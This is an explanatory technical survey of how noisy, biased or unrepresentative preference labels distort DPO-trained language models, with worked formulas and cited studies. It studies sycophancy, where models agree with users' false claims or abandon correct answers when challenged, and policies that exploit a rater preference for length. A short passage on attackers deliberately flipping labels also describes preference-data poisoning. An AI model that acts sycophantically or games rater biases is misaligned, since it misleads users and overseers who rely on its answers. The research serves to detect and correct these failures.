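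Im and Li tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using statements that express a particular attitude and flip rates from 0 to 50%. The average vectors of the two kinds of statement were 18.3 units apart for a willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents who cannot communicate) and 5.1 apart for a desire to remove safety precautions. The model tolerated more flips on the acausal trade statements before its accuracy fell. Across three Llama models, robustness increased with separation, so tolerance for noise depends on the model as well as the data. Im and Li suggest measuring separation before training and choosing a noise-robust loss if the separation is small.

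The theorem is about how often the implicit reward ranks a pair correctly. In the Pythia experiments on over-optimisation, this accuracy had little relation to the quality of the summaries that DPO models wrote. A policy could therefore meet the guarantee and still write worse answers. The one-token setting also leaves out most of what makes long responses hard to compare.

If each pair has its own flip rate, Im and Li expect their result to hold with the average rate, because the proof depends only on how many labels are wrong. This seems reasonable when the unreliable pairs are scattered among similar reliable ones. The result would not hold for a subject on which most labels are wrong, as in the example with 80% errors.

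### Deliberately chosen flips

An attacker who chooses which labels to change can do more harm to a policy than the same number of random errors would. Im and Li briefly consider a worst case in which at most $N^c$ of $N$ labels are wrong, with $c$ below one. For 10,000 pairs and $c = 0.5$, that is at most 100 labels, or 1%. They expect a higher error bound than for random flips because the analysis has to allow for the most damaging choice of labels, but they do not prove or test this.

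Random flips at a rate of 1% leave a correct majority on almost every subject. The same number of flips concentrated on one narrow subject may outnumber the correct labels there, and the policy then learns the wrong preference as if raters had agreed on it. The average noise rate would hardly change, and a filter that treats the majority label as correct would discard the remaining correct labels. Developers who cannot trust all their raters therefore need to compare labels by subject and by rater, and to have independent people relabel a sample on subjects where a reversed preference would do the most harm.

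## How biases shared by raters grow in training

Honest raters can do the same damage as an attacker if they share a preference for the wrong kind of answer. Suppose a user states a false belief, and one response agrees with it while the other corrects it. Some raters will choose the agreeing response because it sounds friendlier, and others because they hold the same belief. These errors all favor agreement, so they don't cancel out as random errors do.

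If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing response, collecting more labels does not remove that bias. The observed share will typically be within about five points of 60% with 100 labels, and within half a point with 10,000. Majority voting makes the bias stronger. A single rater picks the agreeing response 60% of the time, but a majority of three picks it 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it 98% of the time.

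Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, distinguish this shift from the similar judgements that raters may make when they work together. If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from raters whose preference has moved by $\delta$, the observed share moves from $p_0$ to $p_0 + f\delta$, however many labels there are. Correlation between raters makes that share harder to estimate. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Hiring more independent raters would restore the precision but would not remove the shift.

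### From a small majority to near-certainty

Suppose the reference policy agrees with a user's false claim half the time, 60% of raters prefer agreement, and $\beta = 0.1$. As in the earlier worked example, DPO's optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$:

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{10} = 1.5^{10} \approx 57.7.$$

The policy therefore agrees with the false claim roughly 98% of the time. The next table gives this rate for other majorities and values of $\beta$, with the same reference policy.

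| Raters who prefer agreement | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 53% | 53% | 56% | 77% | 92% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The middle row matches an illustrative case from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, in which a fifth of the labels shift by 15 points, for an average lean of three points. That lean would be hard to notice in a dataset, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it produces a policy that agrees three times out of four.

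Other losses amplify this bias by different amounts. If 60% of raters prefer agreement and $\beta = 0.1$, a model that reaches the optimal gaps in implicit reward given earlier agrees 88% of the time with IPO and more than 99.9% of the time with SLiC.

These figures describe an ideal optimum for one prompt with many labels. An average over a dataset can obscure differences between prompts. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the agreeing response on half of the prompts and 40% prefer it on the other half. The average is still 60%, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy almost always agrees on the first half and agrees about 2% of the time on the second.

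### The taste for agreement

The 60% figure is an assumption, but there is evidence that raters favour agreement. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse a user's belief at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in several commercial assistants and looked for a cause in existing human preference data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found raters more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Those data are early, and developers may since have given raters better instructions.

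Feedback from users may have a similar bias. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, made it noticeably sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI publicly attributed this to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in post-training. A user who likes an answer in the moment may not endorse it later. The case does not show that DPO was responsible.

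### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a general condition for optimisation to make a trait more common. They use $\beta$ for the inverse of DPO's $\beta$, so the formulas here convert it. Let $g(x,y)$ measure the trait, for example one if the response agrees with a false claim and zero if it does not. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$, so the average of $g$ changes by

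$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

The covariance is positive if responses with the trait tend to have larger values of $e^{r/\beta}$. In the 60% example, if the score for correction is zero, $e^{r/\beta}$ is 1 for correction and 57.7 for agreement. The covariance is then $0.25 \times 56.7 \approx 14.2$ and $Z(x)$ is about 29.3, so agreement rises by 48 points, from 50% to 98%.

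For a yes-or-no trait, the covariance contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the reference policy shows the trait. This factor is small when $p$ is near 0 or 1, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect almost disappears for a model confident in its own knowledge. But that depends on $\beta$. With the same raters and $\beta = 0.1$, training raises the rate of agreement with the false claim from 1% to 37%. The starting rate has to be about 0.01% for agreement to stay below 1%.

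#### Tracing the reward back to the labels

Shapira and colleagues then ask which labels lead to a reward that favours agreement. Only comparisons between an agreeing response $y_1$ and a correcting response $y_0$ can settle this. For such mixed pairs they define a bias statistic, which under the Bradley-Terry model is the average log-odds that raters choose agreement:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right].$$

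If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters exactly, agreement has a higher average reward whenever $B(x)$ is positive. If the fit is only approximate, this holds only when $B(x)$ exceeds a margin that depends on the size of the error. When $\beta$ is so large that the policy hardly moves, the sign of the average reward gap determines whether agreement rises or falls.

The average can be misleading when optimisation is stronger. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing response is grossly wrong. The statistic is about $-0.09$, which suggests that training will reduce agreement. But the policy can drop the grossly wrong responses and keep the other agreeing ones. Starting from an even split, agreement falls only if $\beta$ is above about 10, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it rises to 98%. The original DPO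 experiments used $\beta$ values of 5 or less, so a developer who measures $B(x)$ also needs to check the most favoured agreeing responses.

The bias is towards the user's opinion, whichever side of a debate that is, so a dataset with equal numbers of prompts from both sides can still teach a policy to agree with users on either side. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses, because a rater whose prompt contains a misconception will favour the response that confirms it. They have not tested this, but a developer could by having other people label the same responses.

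#### Tests with reward models

To measure how common the bias is, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The responses endorsing the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer with "Are you sure?".

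On most prompts, the reward models scored correction higher than agreement. The researchers next used best-of-N sampling, in which they sampled several responses per prompt from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score. Sycophancy rose with the number of samples on prompts where agreement scored higher, and fell on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning with PPO than before it.

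The theory applies to DPO's ideal optimum, because that is the same policy $\pi^*$ with the implicit reward in place of $r$. However, it assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, which actual DPO runs do not have. The experiments used separate reward models, so their results do not carry over to DPO.

### Sycophancy after DPO

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answer with one of 11 messages, such as "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself." The sycophancy rate is how often the model switched to a wrong answer. For OLMo-3-7B, it rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after.

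No human rater labelled these training pairs. Nearly half of them are the pairs mentioned earlier, in which a large Qwen 3 model wrote the chosen response and a very small one wrote the rejected response. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic on the same test, so the chosen response always came from the more sycophantic model, much as it would if raters shared a bias towards sycophancy. When the researchers trained a student on these pairs alone, its sycophancy rate was 35%, compared with 0.6% when they reversed the labels.

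Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Larger models also tended to be more sycophantic, so pairs with a bigger difference in sycophancy probably differed more in other ways too. The correlation does not show which difference the students learned from.

Six other preference losses raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. (The one called IPO is not identity preference optimisation.) Training the model to imitate only the chosen responses raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. The contrast between chosen and rejected responses therefore seems to matter more than the content of the chosen response.

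DPO does not always have this effect. The official Tülu 3 8B model became slightly less sycophantic during DPO, which used pairs of responses drawn from many models and judged by GPT-4o. When Blank and colleagues repeated that stage with pairs from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

#### A bias that audits miss

An audit of the OLMo data for sycophantic responses would have found little. A judge model classed 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was chosen just 10.6% of the time. Yet the trained model gave in more often when a user challenged a correct answer.

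The theory of mixed pairs may still be right, because $B(x)$ describes one prompt at a time. Only 11 examples in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none of them showed the model abandoning a correct answer. $B(x)$ cannot predict behaviour on a kind of prompt that the data barely contain, where the policy has to generalise from other differences between the responses.

Filtering hardly reduced sycophancy either, even when the researchers removed as many as 60,000 pairs whose internal representations pointed most strongly towards the change in behaviour. About 75,000 randomly chosen Qwen pairs were enough to reproduce the full effect. If each pair contributes a little, the pairs left after filtering could still be enough to produce it.

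### Length, the best-measured case

Length is much easier to measure than agreement. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that chosen responses were on average only 5% longer than rejected ones in Anthropic's conversations and 8% longer in the Reddit summaries. After DPO training on these datasets, Pythia 2.8B wrote answers about twice as long, well outside the usual range of lengths in the data. Runs with a smaller $\beta$ produced longer answers.

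Length had little or no relationship with the implicit reward on responses from the dataset, so a developer who looked for length bias on held-out pairs would have found almost none. On the policy's own answers, length explained 30–46% of the variation in the implicit reward.

Part of that relationship would appear even if no rater had cared about length. As shown earlier, a policy's average implicit reward on its own text is proportional to its KL divergence from the reference, and each extra token tends to increase that divergence. The doubling in answer length is better evidence of exploitation.

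Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar regression for each model size and checkpoint in their scaling experiments. Length explained more of the implicit reward in weaker models, especially the 1B one, and under smaller KL budgets. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest feature that predicts the labels. This is compatible with the longer answers that Park and colleagues saw at a small $\beta$, which allows a large budget, because the regression measures length's share of the implicit reward. With a larger budget, a policy can lengthen its answers further while also learning other features, which reduces that share.

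#### Adding a penalty

Park and colleagues subtract $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and repeat the DPO derivation. With $u$ for the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses, the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(u + \alpha|y_c| - \alpha|y_r|\big).$$

The policy needs a smaller gap between the two responses when the chosen one is longer, because length already explains part of the label, and a larger gap when it is shorter. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer reduces the required gap by one point, which at $\beta = 0.1$ divides the odds in its favour by about 22,000.

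The penalty kept answers close to their original length. On Anthropic's conversations, the unpenalised run almost doubled its answer length within the first tenth of a pass, and its win rate peaked there. The penalised run kept improving over two passes and finished with a higher win rate, at less than 40% of the KL divergence. Across the main comparisons, though, penalties changed win rates only slightly at a given $\beta$, and the changes were not statistically significant. The gain was clearer when answers were the same length. Penalised runs with a small $\beta$ produced answers as short as those from unpenalised runs with $\beta = 0.5$, and their win rates were close to 20% better on the conversations and 15% better on the summaries.

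GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and it also favors longer responses. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which the win rates GPT-4 gave models had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in their responses. When a judge shares the raters' bias, a model that exploits the bias appears to have improved.

Penalising length did not end over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues added the same penalty to the 2.8B model, win rates still rose and then fell, and they suggest the penalty may have made the decline worse. At small KL budgets, the penalised model did worse than the unpenalised one. If length had been the only flaw in the labels, controlling it should have removed the decline.

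*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces a second correction, which changes how the loss treats the likelihood of long responses. The change shortened outputs by 10–40% and improved performance, particularly on reasoning. This suggests that at least some of the extra length was padding.

### Why more pairs of the same kind do not help

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study a simplified policy whose log-probabilities depend linearly on features of the response. Some features reflect real quality, and others, which they call spurious, only tend to accompany it in the training data. With one quality feature and one length feature, their result has a simple form. Scale the features so that the average squared difference within a pair is one for each. Let $\mu_q$ and $\mu_l$ be the chosen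 response's average lead in quality and length, and let $\rho$ measure how far the two differences go together. For small gaps in implicit reward, the weight that DPO puts on length is

$$w_l = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_l - \rho\,\mu_q}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The formula does not depend on the number of pairs, so more data make the estimate of $w_l$ more precise but do not move it towards zero. The weight does harm when the policy is given prompts for which longer answers are no better.

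The numerator measures how much longer chosen responses are than their quality would predict. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\mu_q = 0.4$, quality predicts a length lead of 0.2, so a lead of 0.2 gives a weight of zero and a lead of 0.3 gives a positive weight. If the developer balances the dataset so that $\mu_l = 0$, the weight becomes negative and the policy learns to prefer short answers. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) acknowledges that its own method has a related limit, because cancelling the average bias towards a style does not remove the effect of any correlation between style and content.

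Moya, Semendinger and colleagues conclude that either an average lead in length or a correlation between length and quality will generally produce a nonzero weight on length. But by the formula, if raters judged quality alone, in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and the features captured quality fully, then $\mu_l$ would equal $\rho\,\mu_q$ and DPO would ignore length however strongly it correlated with quality. A lasting bias therefore requires raters who reward length itself, or a policy that represents quality poorly.

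### Penalising agreement

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false claim. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's agreeing and correcting responses. In the 60% example, $\lambda = 0.1 \times \log 57.7 \approx 0.41$, which cancels the raters' preference exactly. The policy then agrees with the false claim half the time, as it did before training. The penalty prevents amplification, but it does not make the model more accurate than its starting point.

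They did not test this penalty, but they cite an earlier study in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The derivation by Park and colleagues works for any penalty, so a developer could replace length with an agreement score in the DPO loss. However, the penalty would have almost nothing to correct in the OLMo data, where chosen and rejected responses agreed with users about equally often.

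The penalty also needs a detector that recognises when a response endorses a false belief the user has implied. Users often imply a belief through how they frame a question, and a response can endorse it by leaving something out. If the detector misses such cases, training will favour those forms of agreement.

### Auditing the conditions of rating

Working conditions may also bias raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that long exposure to distressing material could change what raters reward, for example by making them favour responses that immediately validate a person's feelings over those that move on to practical help. Raters with the same employer, schedule and material could change in the same way. Neither checks of agreement between raters nor held-out labels from the same workforce would reveal this.

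This is a hypothesis with no results so far. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of psychological strain concerns content moderators and safety labellers, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers. Their most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating responses grows with cumulative exposure. Testing it requires individual rating histories, which only developers and their contractors have.

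The audit that outsiders could run examines models instead of raters. It uses 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases, and measures features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings. The planned pilot compares Tülu 3 8B before DPO, after DPO and after later reinforcement learning. The pilot could show whether validation increases on distressing prompts during DPO, but GPT-4o rated the newly generated pairs for that stage. An increase would therefore not be evidence about the state of human raters, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept. A developer could test this more directly by giving the same pairs to rested and recently exposed raters.

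### Pairs of equal quality

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues propose *tie training*, which adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature and labels each pair at random. Suppose the ties differ only in length. Random labels favour neither long nor short responses, so the numerator of $w_l$ stays the same. But any weight on length now makes the policy confidently wrong on half of the ties. If the ties add $\tau$ to the average squared difference in length, the weight becomes

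$$w_l = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_l - \rho\,\mu_q}{1+\tau-\rho^2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, ties with $\tau = 0.75$ halve the weight on length. More ties shrink it further, though never quite to zero.

Some ties are more useful than others, because training on a tie corrects nothing if the policy already gives both responses the same implicit reward. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore train a model on the ordinary pairs first and then pick the ties with the largest gap in implicit reward. They tested this with DPO on Llama 3.2 1B in two artificial tasks. In the first, the model recommended one of two hotels, and irrelevant details such as the building's age correlated positively with quality in training and negatively in the test. In the second, safe responses usually contained more emojis than unsafe ones in training and fewer in the test.

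| 500 added ties | Accuracy on hotels | Accuracy on emojis |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| Largest implicit-reward gap | 92.1% | 68.4% |

The researchers built these ties by changing features they already knew to be irrelevant, for example by deleting every emoji from a response. This method works for decoration and, with careful editing, for length. It doesn't work for agreement with a false claim, because removing the agreement also improves the response, so the two versions are no longer tied. Moya, Matlia and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties from natural preference data.

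#### Biases nobody has named

A length penalty corrects only length, and an agreement penalty corrects only the agreement its detector finds. An audit of raters' working conditions can detect only the changes it measures. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* tries to correct verbosity, agreeable tone and sycophancy together, but in a separate reward model, which direct methods lack.

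Ties can partly address this problem, because giving equally good responses random preference labels discourages the model from relying on any feature that differs between them, including features the developer has not identified. A developer could ask careful raters, with time and access to sources, to find such pairs, then add them with random labels to a large dataset that was labelled quickly. The model would then rely somewhat less on features that hasty raters reward and careful raters ignore.

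Tie training is limited by the judgement of the careful raters. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a reader and a respondent agree that ties cannot improve a model beyond the best available measure of quality. If careful raters also prefer a confident tone, they will not judge confident and hesitant versions of the same answer to be equally good. The pair will then be left out of the ties, and the policy will stay biased towards confidence.

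## Unrepresentative raters and comparisons

A preference dataset samples both the people the model will serve and the responses it could write. Developers choose who does the rating and which responses the raters compare, and either choice can bias the policy even if every rater is careful and honest.

### Who does the rating

The best-documented rater pools are the early ones. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documents on six model families, including InstructGPT, for which OpenAI hired 40 contractors. About 53% were in South-East Asia and 17% in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and 90% had a university education. These percentages probably describe very few people. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports 19 replies to a job-satisfaction survey sent with the demographic survey. If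 about as many people answered both, each person accounts for about five percentage points.

OpenAI's earlier summarisation project also had few labellers, and Stiennon and colleagues describe the 21 who answered a survey as more likely to be White and American. Anthropic's raters in 2022 all lived in the United States, and 68% were White. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) count 115 people who made the 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's public dataset, an average of nearly 1,500 each. The dataset does not record who gave which label.

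Developers have since disclosed much less. Xu and colleagues, citing Chalkidis, write that developers of major models "virtually stopped" reporting on annotators' backgrounds or training after 2022. Chalkidis's review supports the claim about backgrounds, since it lists no rater demographics for GPT-4 or for any Llama, Gemini, Gemma or Qwen model. The claim about training is a little too strong. Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 describes tests of reading, writing and judgement on sensitive topics, though Chalkidis notes that these may have applied only to people who wrote example answers. Alibaba trained Qwen 2 with DPO on rankings by human annotators, but its documents give no information about who they were.

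Academic datasets are more open. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) draws on 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including census-representative samples from Britain and the United States, and links every rating to a profile of the rater. But each prompt in PRISM has only one rater, so an apparent difference in preferences between two groups may come from differences in the questions they asked.

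A survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues avoids this problem because everyone chose from the same answers. Its 15,000 participants formed nationally representative samples of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, they chose between a balanced response, a model's default answer, and responses that leaned towards opposite values, such as tradition or secular reasoning. In all five countries preferences clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people leaned clearly in each direction. Recruiting raters from more countries would not be enough, because so much of the variation lies within each country.

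The mix of raters can reverse which answer a policy learns to favour. Suppose older people are half of a model's users but a fifth of its raters, and 70% of older people and 40% of younger people prefer answer A. Then 55% of users prefer A, but only 46% of the labels are for A. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, DPO's optimal policy favours the other answer by about 5 to 1. Labels matching the users' split would have made it favour A by about 7 to 1.

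Xu and colleagues recommend using quotas during recruitment and weights afterwards, as survey researchers do. In this example, each older rater's label would count 2.5 times and each younger rater's 0.625 times, which restores the 55%. Weighting requires a record of who gave each label. It also assumes that older raters have the same tastes as other older people, but people who label text online for pay may be unusual in ways that age does not capture.

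### Majorities instead of averages

Even a perfect sample of users leaves a problem if those users want different things. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, divide a population into user types, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores $r_u$. The share of people who prefer one response to another is then an average over types:

$$P(y \succ y') = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma\big(r_u(y) - r_u(y')\big)\big].$$

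If one policy has to serve everyone, they argue, it should maximise the average reward across types. DPO instead ranks responses by their normalised Borda count, the average chance of beating an alternative drawn from the dataset:

$$B(y) = \sum_{y'} D(y')\, P(y \succ y').$$

Here $D(y')$ is how often the dataset's developers sampled response $y'$. The result follows from the DPO loss. For a policy flexible enough to give each response any probability, the loss reaches its minimum when every response's predicted win rate matches its real one:

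$$\sum_{y'} D(y')\, \sigma\big(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y')\big) = B(y).$$

The left side increases with the implicit reward $\hat r(y)$, so ranking responses by implicit reward or by Borda count gives the same order.

Suppose there are two equally common types and three responses. Type A scores the responses 6, 1 and 4, and type B scores them 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second response is best by that standard. The Bradley-Terry model gives these preferences:

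| Comparison | Type A | Type B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First beats second | 99.3% | 0.2% | 49.8% |
| First beats third | 88.1% | 26.9% | 57.5% |
| Second beats third | 4.7% | 99.3% | 52.0% |

The second response narrowly beats the first head to head, but the first does better against the third. The winner by Borda count therefore depends on how often the third response is sampled, even if nobody's preferences change. If the third response makes up 2% of the samples and the other two share the rest equally, DPO ranks the second response highest. At 4%, DPO ranks the first response highest. The switch comes at about 3.7%.

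The two responses' Borda counts differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point on either side of the switch, so the reversal would hardly affect the policy. The larger effect is that DPO treats the two responses as nearly equal, whereas with $\beta = 0.1$ a policy that maximised the average reward would produce the second about 148 times as often as the first. A comparison cannot show how much more strongly type B feels, because a lead of five points and a lead of six both produce the same choice more than 99% of the time.

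Shirali and colleagues also give an example with summaries of different lengths. One third of users score short, medium and long summaries 0, 1 and 4, one third score them 4, 1 and 0, and the last third score them 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium summaries have an average of 1. But two of the three types of user prefer medium to short, and two prefer medium to long, so the medium summary wins slightly more than half of its comparisons. With even sampling and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's optimal policy writes a medium summary about 1.14 times as often as each of the others, while the average-reward policy would write each of the others 28 times as often as a medium one.

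Some developers might prefer the compromise, since the average-reward policy gives many users a summary of the length they dislike. Average reward is also a flawed standard because a large score difference in the Bradley-Terry model means that someone chooses consistently, which is not quite the same as caring a lot. A careful rater therefore counts for more than a hesitant one who cares just as much.

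Shirali and colleagues defend the average because developers can't learn the absolute level of anyone's scores from comparisons. A developer who wanted to protect the worst-off type might rank responses by the lower of the two types' scores. In the two-type example, the third response would win. If type B's scores all rose by 10, no rater's choices would change, but the first response would win instead. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the types' scores avoid this problem. They accept that the choice of weights is a social question, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

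#### A test on survey data

To see whether real opinions produce such reversals, Shirali and colleagues used surveys by the Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with answers from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). They estimated scores for Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning. When all answers were sampled equally, C had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it only second or third. D had the highest average reward. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the Borda winner.

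In a test on 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, changing the sampling could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%). For half of those 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. Respondents each picked one answer rather than comparing pairs, so the comparisons were simulated from fitted scores. The results suggest that opinion on most questions is not divided in a way that makes sampling matter, but that the problem is common enough to concern a developer whose dataset covers thousands of subjects.

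More data does not help, because the Borda result already describes DPO with unlimited labels and every response covered. A larger dataset only brings the policy closer to the Borda ranking. Classical RLHF has the same problem if developers fit one reward model to everyone's labels, because the reward model is trained to minimise the same loss.

### When the policy cannot fit every comparison

The Borda argument assumes a policy that can give each response any probability. In a real network, all responses share the same parameters, so changing one probability changes others. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study what DPO does when no setting of the parameters reproduces the true reward. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. With $n_{y,y'}$ comparisons of each pair of responses, DPO looks for the parameters $\theta$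 that minimise

$$\sum_{(y,y')} n_{y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{y,y'} \,\|\, p^{\theta}_{y,y'}\big),$$

where $p^*$ is the true probability that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$ and $p^\theta$ is the policy's prediction. If a perfect fit exists, every term can be zero and the counts have no effect. Otherwise the policy fits the most frequent comparisons at the expense of the rest.

Their example has one type of user and three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can make A more likely only by making B less likely. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. The best policy has a lower $\theta$, which favours B. But training with DPO on comparisons of A with C pushes $\theta$ up, because A is better than C. The table shows the result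 of DPO with $\beta = 1$ and unlimited correct labels, if comparisons of A with B are as common as comparisons of B with C.

| Comparisons of A with C | Probability of B, the best response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 1.00 |
| 33% of the data | 48% | 1.17 |
| 65% of the data | 33% | 1.00 |
| 90% of the data | 16% | 0.87 |

When nine tenths of the comparisons are between A and C, training halves the probability of the best response and makes the policy worse, even though every label is correct and no response is missing.

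Classical RLHF avoids this failure if its reward model is accurate. The policy can always stay at the reference, so the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective never has a lower average reward than the reference. In the example, reinforcement learning moves the policy towards B regardless of the counts. But a reward model is also a finite network, and if it cannot represent the true reward, its fit depends on the counts in the same way.

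This argument is compatible with the earlier one about unrated responses, where too many policies fitted the data. The same network may have enough parameters to fit its training pairs and still be unable to fit the preferences behind them across all prompts. How badly a large language model is misspecified is unknown. In their general analysis, Gopalan and colleagues also assume a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy close to the reference, whereas many developers use small values.

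#### Extra variables

Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds a free parameter $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty keeps these parameters from accounting for any part of the reward that would change the policy under RLHF. In the example, $\delta$ must be the same for A and B. The true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 are then the sum of $-0.5$, $0.5$ and 0, which the policy can represent, and $1.5$, $1.5$ and 0, which $\delta$ supplies. B becomes more likely regardless of the counts.

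After training with AuxDPO on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. When the researchers trained on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, the scores were 52.0% for AuxDPO and 46.6% for DPO. These large gains don't establish that misspecification caused DPO's lower scores, because AuxDPO's free number for each response could also have helped by offsetting some wrong labels. Each MMLU-Pro question has one correct answer, so the test doesn't show how AuxDPO handles differences in taste.

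### Chosen and rejected responses

How often each comparison appears is partly up to the developer, who also decides how good the compared responses are. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a formula for the policy from the two kinds of response in the data. Let $\pi_c$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_r$ that of rejected ones. If the two are drawn independently, the policy with the lowest DPO loss satisfies

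$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The formula does not require the Bradley-Terry model, but it does require the chosen and rejected responses to be independent, which they usually are not in human comparisons. In the first worked example, 75% of raters preferred response A to response B. A makes up 75% of chosen responses and 25% of rejected ones, so the formula gives odds of 9 to 1 at $\beta = 1$, but DPO's true optimum is 3 to 1. The error arises because the response a rater does not choose is automatically the rejected one.

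The formula suits synthetic pairs better, such as pairs where a large model writes every chosen response and a small model writes every rejected one. For these pairs, it predicts that the policy will exaggerate whatever the large model does more often than the small one. This agrees with Blank and colleagues, who found that students' sycophancy followed the log ratio of their two teachers' sycophancy rates.

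Pan and colleagues also tested whether the preferred or the rejected response in a pair matters more. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of different quality. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7%.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on Open Assistant 2 |
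|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 19.6% |
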